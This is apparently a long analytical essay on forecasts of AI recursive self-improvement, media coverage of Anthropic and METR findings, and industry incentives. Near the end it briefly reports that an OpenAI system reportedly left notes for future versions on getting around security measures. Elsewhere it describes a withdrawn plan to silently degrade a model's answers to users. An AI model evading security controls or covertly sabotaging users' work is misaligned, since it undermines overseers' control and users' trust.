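Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Its two questions each had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters in July. The question with the later date uses a harder test, which includes a robot assembling a model car. A system could automate AI research without being able to do that. The two AI Impacts results are stranger, because doing every occupation is hardly a harder goal than doing every task, yet the same survey put them 69 years apart. The wording of the question clearly changed the answers far more than the difference in meaning justified.

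Different definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the FRI panel, though. Lifland and colleagues see a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as demanding as the FRI definition. Part of the gap may be due to the FRI panel answering six months before METR's report. Most of the rest must come from different beliefs about how strong the feedback is and how far success on tests carries over to real work. Alexander says the speed of recursive self-improvement is one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast, and that progress could stall for lack of compute or accelerate sharply.

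Company targets have the same problem. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. A system could meet that description while people still chose the research programme, so OpenAI could hit the target on time without recursive self-improvement running without human direction. OpenAI also has a strong reason to pursue the target and to declare it met, which makes it a different kind of evidence from a prediction.

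### The forecasters' record

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. FRI found in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Naam, who argues against an intelligence explosion, admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. But experts who are wrong about benchmarks can still be right about automation, since models have often improved much faster on tests than at finishing real research tasks without help.

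Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate implies about 1.7, although the low end of its range would make him right. Greenblatt has followed the subject closely for years, so his miss is more informative than that of a survey panellist who spent little time on the question. It suggests that public data were a poor guide to what was happening inside Anthropic.

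Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. When the AI Futures Project graded the early part of *AI 2027*, it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That average included benchmark scores and data centre construction. On uplift, the measure closest to recursive self-improvement, the grade was just 17%. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the predicted level, and later exceeded the prediction.

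Within the same year, the group first judged the scenario far too fast on AI's help with research and later judged it five months too slow. Real progress between the two judgements explains some of the change. But the first relied on rough estimates of that help made outside the companies, and the second relied on a report whose key evidence Anthropic redacted. Kokotajlo's longer record is better than this suggests. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Alexander thought a reader who missed the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years.

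The boldest predictions can soon be checked. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated about a 6% chance of this happening by early 2027, using his own definition of "powerful AI" because he found Anthropic's too imprecise to test.

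## How responses to model releases change belief in the claim

People often revise their view of AI progress after seeing how others respond to a new model. Few do so by rerunning a forecast. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the responses shifted from talk of a plateau to talk of runaway progress, although the Epoch index rose at a nearly constant rate for most of that time. Much of the shift must have come from something other than the pace of progress.

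### When a reaction is evidence

A reaction to a model release is evidence that AI progress is accelerating only to the extent that the reaction is more likely if progress is accelerating than if it is on trend. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has begun to accelerate, and then a new model impresses people. She thinks a new model would impress people 80% of the time if progress were accelerating and 60% of the time if it were on trend, because a new flagship model is usually the best anyone has used. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies her odds by 80/60, which changes them from 1:4 to 1:3 and raises her estimate from 20% to 25%.

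The table compares this with two other things she might see. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| What she sees | Chance if accelerating | Chance if on trend | Her new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are impressed | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| People are not impressed | 20% | 40% | 11% |
| The model scores far above the trend on a fixed scale | 50% | 10% | 56% |

People who post on launch day mostly react to the same figures and to one another, so she would be mistaken to treat ten enthusiastic posts as separate evidence and put her belief in the claim at 82%.

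Reactions also depend on what people expected. A five-point gain on a benchmark will disappoint people who hoped for ten and surprise those who expected two. Judging what caused an acceleration means asking whether the result would be more likely if AI had done much of the research than if the company had simply trained a bigger model.

### GPT-5 and the talk of a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how anticipation grew through repeated delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised expectations further. Before the launch he posted an image of the Death Star from Star Wars, according to The Week's *GPT-5*. At the unveiling he made "pretty big claims" (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*), comparing GPT-3 to a high school student,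 and OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert.

On launch day, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted a researcher who thought GPT-5 was better than its predecessors but a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) reported some praise from people with early access, including the developer Simon Willison, who called it his new favourite model. Ordinary users were harsher, sharing its mistakes in maths and geography and complaining about losing older models, which Altman then restored (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Five days after the launch, Futurism called GPT-5 "a bit of a dud".

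Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from how the product worked. GPT-5 was a collection of models, and a user who got the fast one instead of a reasoning model saw worse answers than GPT-5 could give. But GPT-5 also scored lower than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, with 9.9% to Grok 4's 16%.

Later measurements put GPT-5 on trend. Epoch's line through the record-setting models is at about 150 in August 2025, which is GPT-5's score. Epoch used GPT-5 to fit the line, so the match isn't independent, but if progress had stalled that summer, the next year's models would have fallen below the line. The name made people compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, which it beat by 24 points. But users had already seen most of that improvement in models with other names, such as o3, a strong reasoning model that OpenAI released in April. Four months of progress at the trend rate is less than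 five points.

Given what people had been led to expect, even on-trend progress was likely to disappoint them, so the disappointment was weak evidence of a slowdown. It still made people more likely to believe in one. When Todd wrote about a possible acceleration in spring 2026, he said most people were still debating whether AI had hit a plateau.

People who felt that the underlying model had hardly improved after GPT-4 may have been partly right. In November 2026, OpenAI published a history of its models' log-perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word, where lower is better. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, read the values off the chart. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then barely moved until 2026. This does not mean that progress as a whole had stopped, because the measure leaves out gains from reasoning,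 which probably account for much of the progress in that period.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, people expected a lot from Anthropic's next model, Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) had revealed it in March after a data leak, and Anthropic then called it a "step change" and withheld it from the public as too dangerous. Most people who reacted to the model had never used it. They were responding to Anthropic's documents, a few partners' accounts, and later METR's chart of time horizons.

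In the documents, Anthropic fitted a line to its models' scores on the AECI and let the slope change at a chosen model. With the change at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the new slope was 4.28 times the old one. Some readers multiplied the two months by 4.28 and concluded that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in that time. With the change at Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.86, or just under four months of progress in two, so the larger figure depended almost entirely on how well one model had done.

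Anthropic also said that the gains it could identify came from human research, done without significant help from AI. It had interviewed the people responsible but kept the details secret. If this is right, Mythos Preview was not evidence of recursive self-improvement, even if its gains were large. The statement is more credible than most launch claims because it gave Anthropic's own product less credit.

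In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes many alarmed posts on Twitter. Even Peter Wildeford, whom Marcus considers a sober forecaster, worried that the model had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything on it.

Marcus replied that the 16 hours applied to a 50% success rate, and that METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He also noted that the tasks covered software work, not intelligence in general. Recent gains, he argued, may have come from tools attached to the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, and these might help less where nothing can check the work. He added that Mythos was close to trend on the broader Epoch index, according to Naam's conversion of Anthropic's scores. Finally,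 he argued that a doubling need not continue, just as a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep growing at that rate.

These are good arguments against expecting AI to replace most workers soon, but they are less effective against the claim that AI development is accelerating. A low bar makes a model look more capable than it is, but if the bar stays at 50%, the trend line can still show whether models are improving faster. It also matters little where the gains come from, since a model with better tools can speed up research too. The comparison with the Epoch index was Marcus's best evidence on pace, but it left open whether Anthropic had been behind and then sped up.

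The next results supported Marcus's position. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old AECI trend, while Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it. Mythos could hardly have helped to build a model released so soon afterwards, so Opus 4.7's score was weak evidence about Mythos's effect on research. METR's estimate for Mythos at 80% success was also half the figure Todd had said would suggest an acceleration.

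In November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that a change of slope now fitted its scores better than the one-time jump it had reported earlier. It put the new pace at 1.88 times the old one, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Alarmed readers in April had been right that Anthropic was speeding up, but the eight-months reading overstated the change by more than a factor of two. Todd thought an acceleration could bring an intelligence explosion in one to two years instead of three to four.

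### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, on 9 June 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported the company's claim that the model led nearly all benchmarks, with a larger lead on long and complex tasks. But a passage in the 319-page system card did more than this claim to bring recursive self-improvement into the discussion.

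Anthropic wrote that it had limited how much Fable 5 would help with frontier AI work, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train large models, because recent models could speed up their own development. If Fable 5 detected such a request, Anthropic might make the answer less useful without the user knowing, by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

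Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupted its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and thought the justification still felt like science fiction. Anthropic backed down after widespread outrage from researchers. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* still called it worrying that the company would weaken the model's help for possible competitors, even if it told users.

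Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, proposed in a thread that Willison quotes that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should be free to. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and no company would gain a dangerous lead. He argued that Anthropic was doing the opposite by using its best model for its own research while hindering others.

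Howard's point about power is strong, but the frontier could still advance under his rule. The company in second place could use the top model to build a better one. It would then hold the top spot and have to stop, and the next company could overtake it in the same way. Howard wanted wide access, not a slowdown, and offered the proposal as a test of whether people who call for a slowdown mean it.

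He also assumes that models like Fable 5 speed up AI research, since otherwise it would hardly matter who used them for it. The outrage is therefore weak evidence that they do, and researchers would have objected to secretly degraded answers in any case. The limits themselves are slightly better evidence, because Anthropic lost goodwill by imposing them, but a company that only wanted to slow its rivals might have imposed the same ones. The episode probably made recursive self-improvement more familiar without giving people much reason to believe in it, and Fable 5 itself was close to Epoch's trend line.

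### GPT-6 Astra and two scores on one test

OpenAI warned the public about GPT-6 Astra before its release. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company could not rule out a critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September and three days later published two pieces that discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI). Willison joked that RSI was the company's "new AGI".

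The score that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. People can solve all of these environments. On the day Astra was released, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Each result used a different harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can do and what it remembers from earlier steps. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

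OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize treated 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Spanish newspaper Expansión headed its article *AGI has arrived*, but reported in it that Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

In July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Anyone who compared that with 99.9% saw a gain of 70 points in six weeks, but more than half of it came from changing the harness. OpenAI also had a fair point that users get a more capable system if better memory software lets a model finish a task it would otherwise fail, and an AI researcher would benefit in the same way. The higher score is relevant to judging what Astra can do with good software, but the harness has to stay the same when judging how fast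 models improve.

Even the comparable scores look more sudden than they were. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds of success rose roughly threefold a month from March to July, and at about the same rate from July to September. This takes the score from almost nothing to more than half without any change of pace, because the same improvement in odds adds few points near 0% and many near the middle. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard harness in November, which works out at only 1.4-fold a month since Astra. (He gives Astra 98.6% on OpenAI's harness, slightly less than ARC Prize's figure.)

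Astra was also close to Epoch's trend line. The 99.9% figure made runaway self-improvement easier to believe in, but neither the test nor the index showed it at the time.

### The releases of November 2026

Three large American companies released new flagship models within ten days in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, three Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th. METR had just published its finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch, which introduced the Claude models as Anthropic's first release since that report.

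Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mowshowitz thought it was no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that the difference would show only on difficult, complex or long tasks. Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on paid online work, but scored 85.6% on ProgramBench, below Opus 5.5's 91.2%.

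If Mowshowitz is right, ordinary users are becoming worse judges of progress. Once a model handles everyday requests well, its successor can be much better at month-long research tasks and still seem the same to nearly everyone. A muted reaction would then be likely whether or not progress was accelerating.

The measurements were more informative than the reactions. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 on Epoch's index, about 5.5 points above the extended trend line and at the edge of its 90% interval. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, a score that high is about four times as likely if the pace doubled in June 2026 as it is on the old trend. That would move the reader who began at 20% to 50%. The ratio is a high estimate because the June date fits the result well, and scores can change when Epoch revises the index. But by late November, according to Parekh, OpenAI's best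 public model had also reached about 174, which makes a lucky result from one company less likely.

The day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Mowshowitz thought current models had met the threshold too. In the system card, Anthropic had said it believed internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of its research, though the pace at least doubled in 32 of 100 refits of its data.

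### Marketing, prices and hidden models

*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read model releases and their accompanying documents as advertising to customers and investors. The test for reactions supports this, because a company will praise its new model whether or not progress is speeding up, so the praise should hardly change anyone's belief in the claim. But some statements in these documents are harder to explain as advertising, such as Anthropic's report that Opus 4.7 was on trend. Readers who dismiss the documents altogether would lose some of the best evidence against acceleration.

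A company can choose who tries a model first, and those testers may have unusually hard tasks or know how to get good results. Everyone else also faces rate limits, safeguards and cheaper versions of the model. These differences may be part of why some early testers responded more warmly to GPT-5 than the wider public did.

Price cuts can look like gains in ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that companies launching a more intelligent model now also needed new tools and answers to customers' concerns. Later that month, Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) put a 60% price cut in the headline. Opus 5.5's list price was 60% lower than Fable 5.1's, but 20% lower than that of Opus 5, the model it replaced.

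If a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts and its price halves, a user who can now afford two attempts instead of one succeeds 64% of the time, provided she can tell which one worked. The model itself is no better. Models that cost less to run strengthen the self-improvement loop, but a price cut is poor evidence of lower running costs because list prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

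Public reactions also come late. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of a model that METR had already examined. METR saw an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose to stay below its threshold, though this is speculation. Whether or not it did, the public could not react to the early version's ability at AI research, which is the ability that matters most for the claim.

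OpenAI's researchers seem to have had a similar head start. According to a chart that Willison describes, their daily spending on coding agents rose from around $150 per researcher in early July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's log-perplexity chart also includes an unreleased model at about 0.73, compared with 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate the score fell during 2026, that gap is a lead of about two and a half months.

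Parekh estimates that the fall in 2026 was roughly fifteen times as fast as in the previous three years. This is real evidence that OpenAI's base models improved faster, but it would also be likely if the company had gone back to training much larger models, so it is weak evidence of how much of the work AI did.

### How well documented are the shifts in belief?

The evidence that releases changed people's minds is anecdotal. It comes mainly from journalists, bloggers and forecasters who follow AI closely and publish their reactions. People who were unimpressed are less likely to write anything. An angry post about GPT-5 may also have been a complaint about a missing feature rather than a view on the pace of progress.

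The better-documented changes followed METR's report. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. The AI Futures Project published its revised dates. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his views and was surprised that so many people were surprised. In the system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

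Researchers could measure the effect of a release by asking the same people, a week before it and a week after, to estimate separately how likely it is that AI helps with research, that progress is accelerating, and that AI will soon build its successors alone. They could question a second group over two weeks without a major release to see how much answers drift anyway. Asking again three months later would show whether the change lasted once independent measurements came in.

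## How the press reports the claim

Most people hear about recursive self-improvement from news stories rather than from the documents behind them. Three documents from 2026 led to much of the coverage: Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*, the share prospectus the company updated on 2 November, and METR's report three days later. News agencies kept most of the important qualifiers, though often well below the first paragraph. Headlines and later articles dropped more of them, and some described faster research as a machine that builds itself.

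The articles compared here show how news stories drop qualifiers, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would have to take a random sample of stories about each document and count the qualifiers each one kept. To learn whether a missing qualifier changes what people believe, they would have to show randomly chosen readers the same story with or without the qualifier.

### The June essay

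Anthropic put conditions on its main claim. It said that the trend of handing AI development to AI, "taken far enough, and given enough compute", points to a system that can build its own successor without people. The company added that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic described three scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering but people stay in control of research.

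The table shows phrases from the essay next to the versions in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Fortune (2026) and Open Magazine's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Soon Design Its Own Successor, Raising Control Concerns*. The Open Magazine article credits the Indian news agency ANI.

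| Anthropic | Retelling |
|---|---|
| RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | "soon it will be able to advance itself without human involvement" (Axios) |
| AI is "already accelerating the development of AI" | Claude "is building itself faster than expected" (Tom's Hardware) |
| The world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" | Anthropic is "urging an industrywide pause" (Fortune) |
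| "We are not there yet" | "the world is not there yet" (Open Magazine) |

The last change is the mildest, since Anthropic's "we" may have meant everyone, but Anthropic can only vouch for its own laboratory. Axios is unusual because its headline, which says "could soon help build", is more careful than its first sentence. Outlook Business's headline says AI can build itself, while the article says it could soon do so.

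Fortune's change affects what readers think Anthropic wants. Scientific American quotes the original sentence about an option to pause, and someone can want that option without wanting a pause now. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* kept this distinction even though it was a third-hand account, passing on a Reuters report. It explained that Anthropic wanted several laboratories to be able to slow down together, with clear rules for starting and ending a pause.

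The Free Press Journal's headline puts "Humans May Soon Lose Control" in quotation marks, although the article says only that full self-improvement "might increase the risks" of losing control. The article also repeats the eightfold rise in code per engineer without Anthropic's caveat that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### The threshold in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Enter.co's *Anthropic* gives the whole sentence in Spanish, including the qualification that the estimate rests more on future models than on current ones. It also explains that the threshold is a doubling of the usual pace that is plausibly due to AI. Its headline, however, is that Anthropic's AI is already close to improving itself.

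In a headline on the reading list for Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), TechCrunch describes Anthropic as "very close to RSI capability, aka self-building AI". This presents a claim about speed as a claim about what the AI can do. A company can double its pace while people plan every experiment, so crossing the threshold would not show that AI can build its successor.

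Financial Express goes further and calls the threshold itself recursive self-improvement. It defines this as AI building the next models without significant human intervention, then says it is "already entering practical application" because models write code and run optimisation tests. Those are examples of AI helping researchers, which doesn't meet the article's own definition. The article also says that crossing such a threshold triggers mandatory safety pauses, but none of the measures Anthropic had planned for this threshold requires the company to stop.

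A few words can prevent most of this confusion. KultureGeek's headline, *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*, ends with "in part", and the article explains that Anthropic means development at about twice the expected pace, not autonomous self-improvement.

On 10 November, Anthropic updated the prospectus again to treat the threshold as already met. Readers could easily misunderstand this update. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on Gizmodo, explains that the decision reflects a new assessment of what future models might do, not necessarily a new discovery. But its headline describes an alarm about AI "capable of improving itself".

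### METR's report

METR's finding had more qualifiers to lose. The table compares the Associated Press (AP) story that KSL published with articles from Infobae and Marketplace.

| Qualifier in METR's report | AP | Infobae | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doubling applies to well-specified tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "certain tasks" |
| The true figure could be 1.3 to 3 | No | Yes | No |
| AI's share of the speedup is uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
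| AI mostly assists people or can't yet do the most important work alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR was not confident that there were no bottlenecks | No | Yes | Doesn't mention bottlenecks |
| Anthropic redacted evidence | Yes | Yes | No |

AP did well in covering whether AI is already doing the work alone, the point readers are most likely to get wrong. But its story opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing AI "around twice as quickly" and mentions well-specified tasks only later. It also leaves out METR's range, so readers can't tell that the true increase might be only 30%. Reuters gave a range, and its headline at CNA credited "help from AI".

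AP also reported that the researchers found there were no bottlenecks. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks". Failing to find a bottleneck in 11 weeks does not establish that none exists, especially as METR changed its mind about the subject several times.

In a summary added above the AP text, KSL wrote that Anthropic "is accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". This confuses speed with acceleration, since a pace that doubles once and then holds steady is no longer accelerating. METR estimated the pace and thought a further rise was a serious risk, but it did not measure a doubling of the acceleration.

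Infobae kept all six qualifiers but made a small mistake. It wrote that Anthropic's staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, when 12 was roughly the average answer. Salvaggio, a critic of the claim, attributed 80% of the acceleration to "AI assistance in code development", whereas METR's estimate covered AI's help with research more broadly. Marketplace's short piece, published almost three weeks after the report, still put "could be" in front of AI's share, so later coverage doesn't always drop the qualifiers.

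### Four recurring changes

Press reports can make AI's assistance with research sound like autonomy. In May, Anthropic's research agenda described signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted this but opened with AI "not just coding its own products but building itself". An AI that finds a bug in a training program contributes to the next model, but nobody would ordinarily say it built that model.

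Anthropic shares responsibility for this confusion because it has used "recursive self-improvement" in both senses. In June, it used the term only for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously. In September, according to KSL, chief executive Dario Amodei defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" and said it was already driving progress. A reporter who applies the June definition to Amodei's statement will tell readers that autonomous self-improvement has begun, even if every quotation is accurate.

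Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. Financial Express first reports this as AI generating more than 80% of the company's "internal codebase", which confuses a month's new code with the whole codebase. It gives the figure correctly later in the article. If a codebase has 10 million lines and the company adds 500,000 in a month, 400,000 of them written by Claude, then Claude wrote 80% of the month's code, but those lines make up less than 4% of the codebase.

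Headlines can make a finding about one company sound like a finding about the whole industry. METR studied only Anthropic, as The Indian Express points out. Mowshowitz also makes this clear in his article, but its title, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, doesn't mention Anthropic. He does argue that OpenAI's own statements are consistent with the same acceleration. But someone who reads only the title might expect every company's models to be improving twice as fast, although the public frontier showed no clear change of pace by September.

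**A conditional becomes a prediction.** The Council on Foreign Relations begins its account of self-improving AI with "When it arrives". The think tank believed that Anthropic had understated the danger, and it may have good reasons for its stronger view, but readers could easily mistake the prediction for Anthropic's. If there were a 70% chance that the trend continues far enough, and then a 70% chance of enough compute, the chance of both would be only about half, and changing "could" to "will" would present that as a certainty.

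Qualifiers can also disappear before a journalist sees them. The title of Anthropic's essay, *When AI builds itself*, uses "when" rather than "if". In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus described an earlier case from 2025. He praised METR's technical paper introducing its time horizons for careful warnings about its limits, but complained that METR's blog and tweets left those warnings out. Other people on Twitter then extended the trend to much messier work. Reporters in a hurry are more likely to quote a tweet than the paper.

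### Does 10% smarter mean 10% faster?

Financial Express explains compounding by saying that an AI which becomes 10% smarter "theoretically" becomes 10% faster at making itself smarter. This has two very different meanings, although it sounds like simple arithmetic.

If "faster" means more improvement each month, an AI that gains 10 points a month at level 100 will gain 11 a month at level 110 and 12.1 at level 121. That is steady growth of 10% a month, so the AI's level doubles about every seven months. Because the doubling time never gets shorter, this is rapid progress without an intelligence explosion.

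If "faster" refers to the percentage growth rate, an AI that grows by 10% a month at level 100 will grow by 20% a month at level 200. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. In the economists' equation, this second meaning requires λ − β to equal 1. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used, λ − β is 0.39, so software that is 10% better would raise the growth rate by only about 4%.

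"Smarter" also has no unit. A model that scores 165 on the Epoch index scores 10% higher than one that scores 150, but the percentage is meaningless because the index has no natural zero. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that 15-point gap corresponds to about three doublings of the time horizon, which means the higher-scoring model can do tasks about eight times as long.

### Did Anthropic commission METR's report?

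Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press, describes METR's report as "commissioned by Anthropic". AP says Anthropic "invited" METR to review its data. The difference affects how far readers trust the doubling, because people usually assume the client paid for a commissioned report.

There is good evidence that Anthropic started the process. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, that "we kicked off the process with METR" earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating.

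METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. AI companies do give it free model credits, which have some value to METR because it uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. But the credits are not a fee for the report, so calling the report "commissioned" will mislead most readers.

AP also leaves out context when it calls METR an "independent monitoring group". Anthropic asked for the assessment, decided which data METR could see, and could remove anything non-public from the report. METR would also need the company's cooperation to do similar work again. However, METR took no fee and drew its own conclusions. In May it had also publicly criticised the analytical rigour of one of Anthropic's risk reports, which an evaluator trying to please the company would probably have avoided.

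### Explanatory and sceptical coverage

AP's September explainer, which Fortune published as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), first explains that companies define the term differently. Some count any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others mean only a fully autonomous process. It also explains that when Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its research, it meant that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Without that detail, readers could think that Claude controls the research.

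Fortune's headline was about Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". CityNews quoted the same two experts as Fortune, but its headline was a question about whether AI models will become able to improve autonomously. Different headlines can give readers quite different impressions of the same reporting.

*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), a feature for Der Spiegel, explains how self-improvement might work. An ordinary program stops once it solves the problem it receives, while an "open-ended" algorithm then looks for a harder problem and learns from each one. More than 20 years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. The idea has been difficult to put into practice because such proofs are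 very hard to construct.

Schlak also cited a sceptic, Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI. Yang said that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at judging its own results. If a system can't tell whether its new version is better, the loop may stop after one round. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, put the chance of success at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

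The feature's opening is weaker. It describes notes that an OpenAI system reportedly left for future versions on how to get around security measures. Schlak makes clear that the report is uncertain, but even if it is accurate, leaving such notes is not evidence that the system could build a better model.

Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* gives a reason to expect early limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A new model needs theorists, programmers, systems engineers, people who find data and safety teams, and some of this work is harder to automate than the rest. However, the article defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which the improvements grow with each iteration, and whether they would grow this way is one of the main things in dispute.

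MIT Technology Review questions the claim's timing in the title of its article *AI's recursive self-improvement might not come so quickly after all*. The article opens with what it calls the industry's boldest promise, that AI will soon improve itself with almost no human oversight. Situational Intelligence (2026), a website that dates the article to 18 August, reproduces only the title and this opening, so people who read it there don't see the reasons for the doubt.

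Salvaggio gives reasons for doubt, including Kirgis and colleagues' test of agents on open research questions. He writes that, apart from the engineering, the models "failed spectacularly", and quotes the researchers' conclusion that agents can't learn to choose good hypotheses just by trying to raise their score. The models did fail, but he doesn't mention that the test covered only two papers.

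## Commercial, professional and political interests in the claim

Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about recursive self-improvement (RSI) has a stake in whether others believe in it. AI companies need investors and staff, safety groups need donors, and chipmakers get more orders if their customers expect rapid progress. Critics of the industry have reputations to protect. These interests can distort what people say. They can also change the pace of AI development, because expectations affect how much people invest in it.

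### Expectations that attract money

In *Promising Technology* (1993), the sociologist of technology Harro van Lente described how promises about a technology turn into requirements. Researchers make a promise to win support. Once funders and rivals plan around it, companies fear falling behind if they ignore it. Borup, Brown, Konrad and colleagues argued in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006) that expectations help create the future they describe by attracting money and coordinating people's work. Moore's law is the standard example. Chipmakers expected the number of components on a chip to keep doubling, planned their research around that expectation, and so helped the forecast come true.

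Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the AI industry's spending on computing, Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*. According to The Next Web, Sekhon also admitted that current revenue can't justify the spending.

Google's behaviour fits van Lente's account. In April 2026, as Anthropic moved ahead with Mythos Preview, co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster, according to The Indian Express' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. In Kantrowitz's *Sundar Pichai*, an October interview, Google's chief executive said the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that researchers could have the chips. He said he wanted to stay at the frontier partly because the best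 models will be better at developing the next ones.

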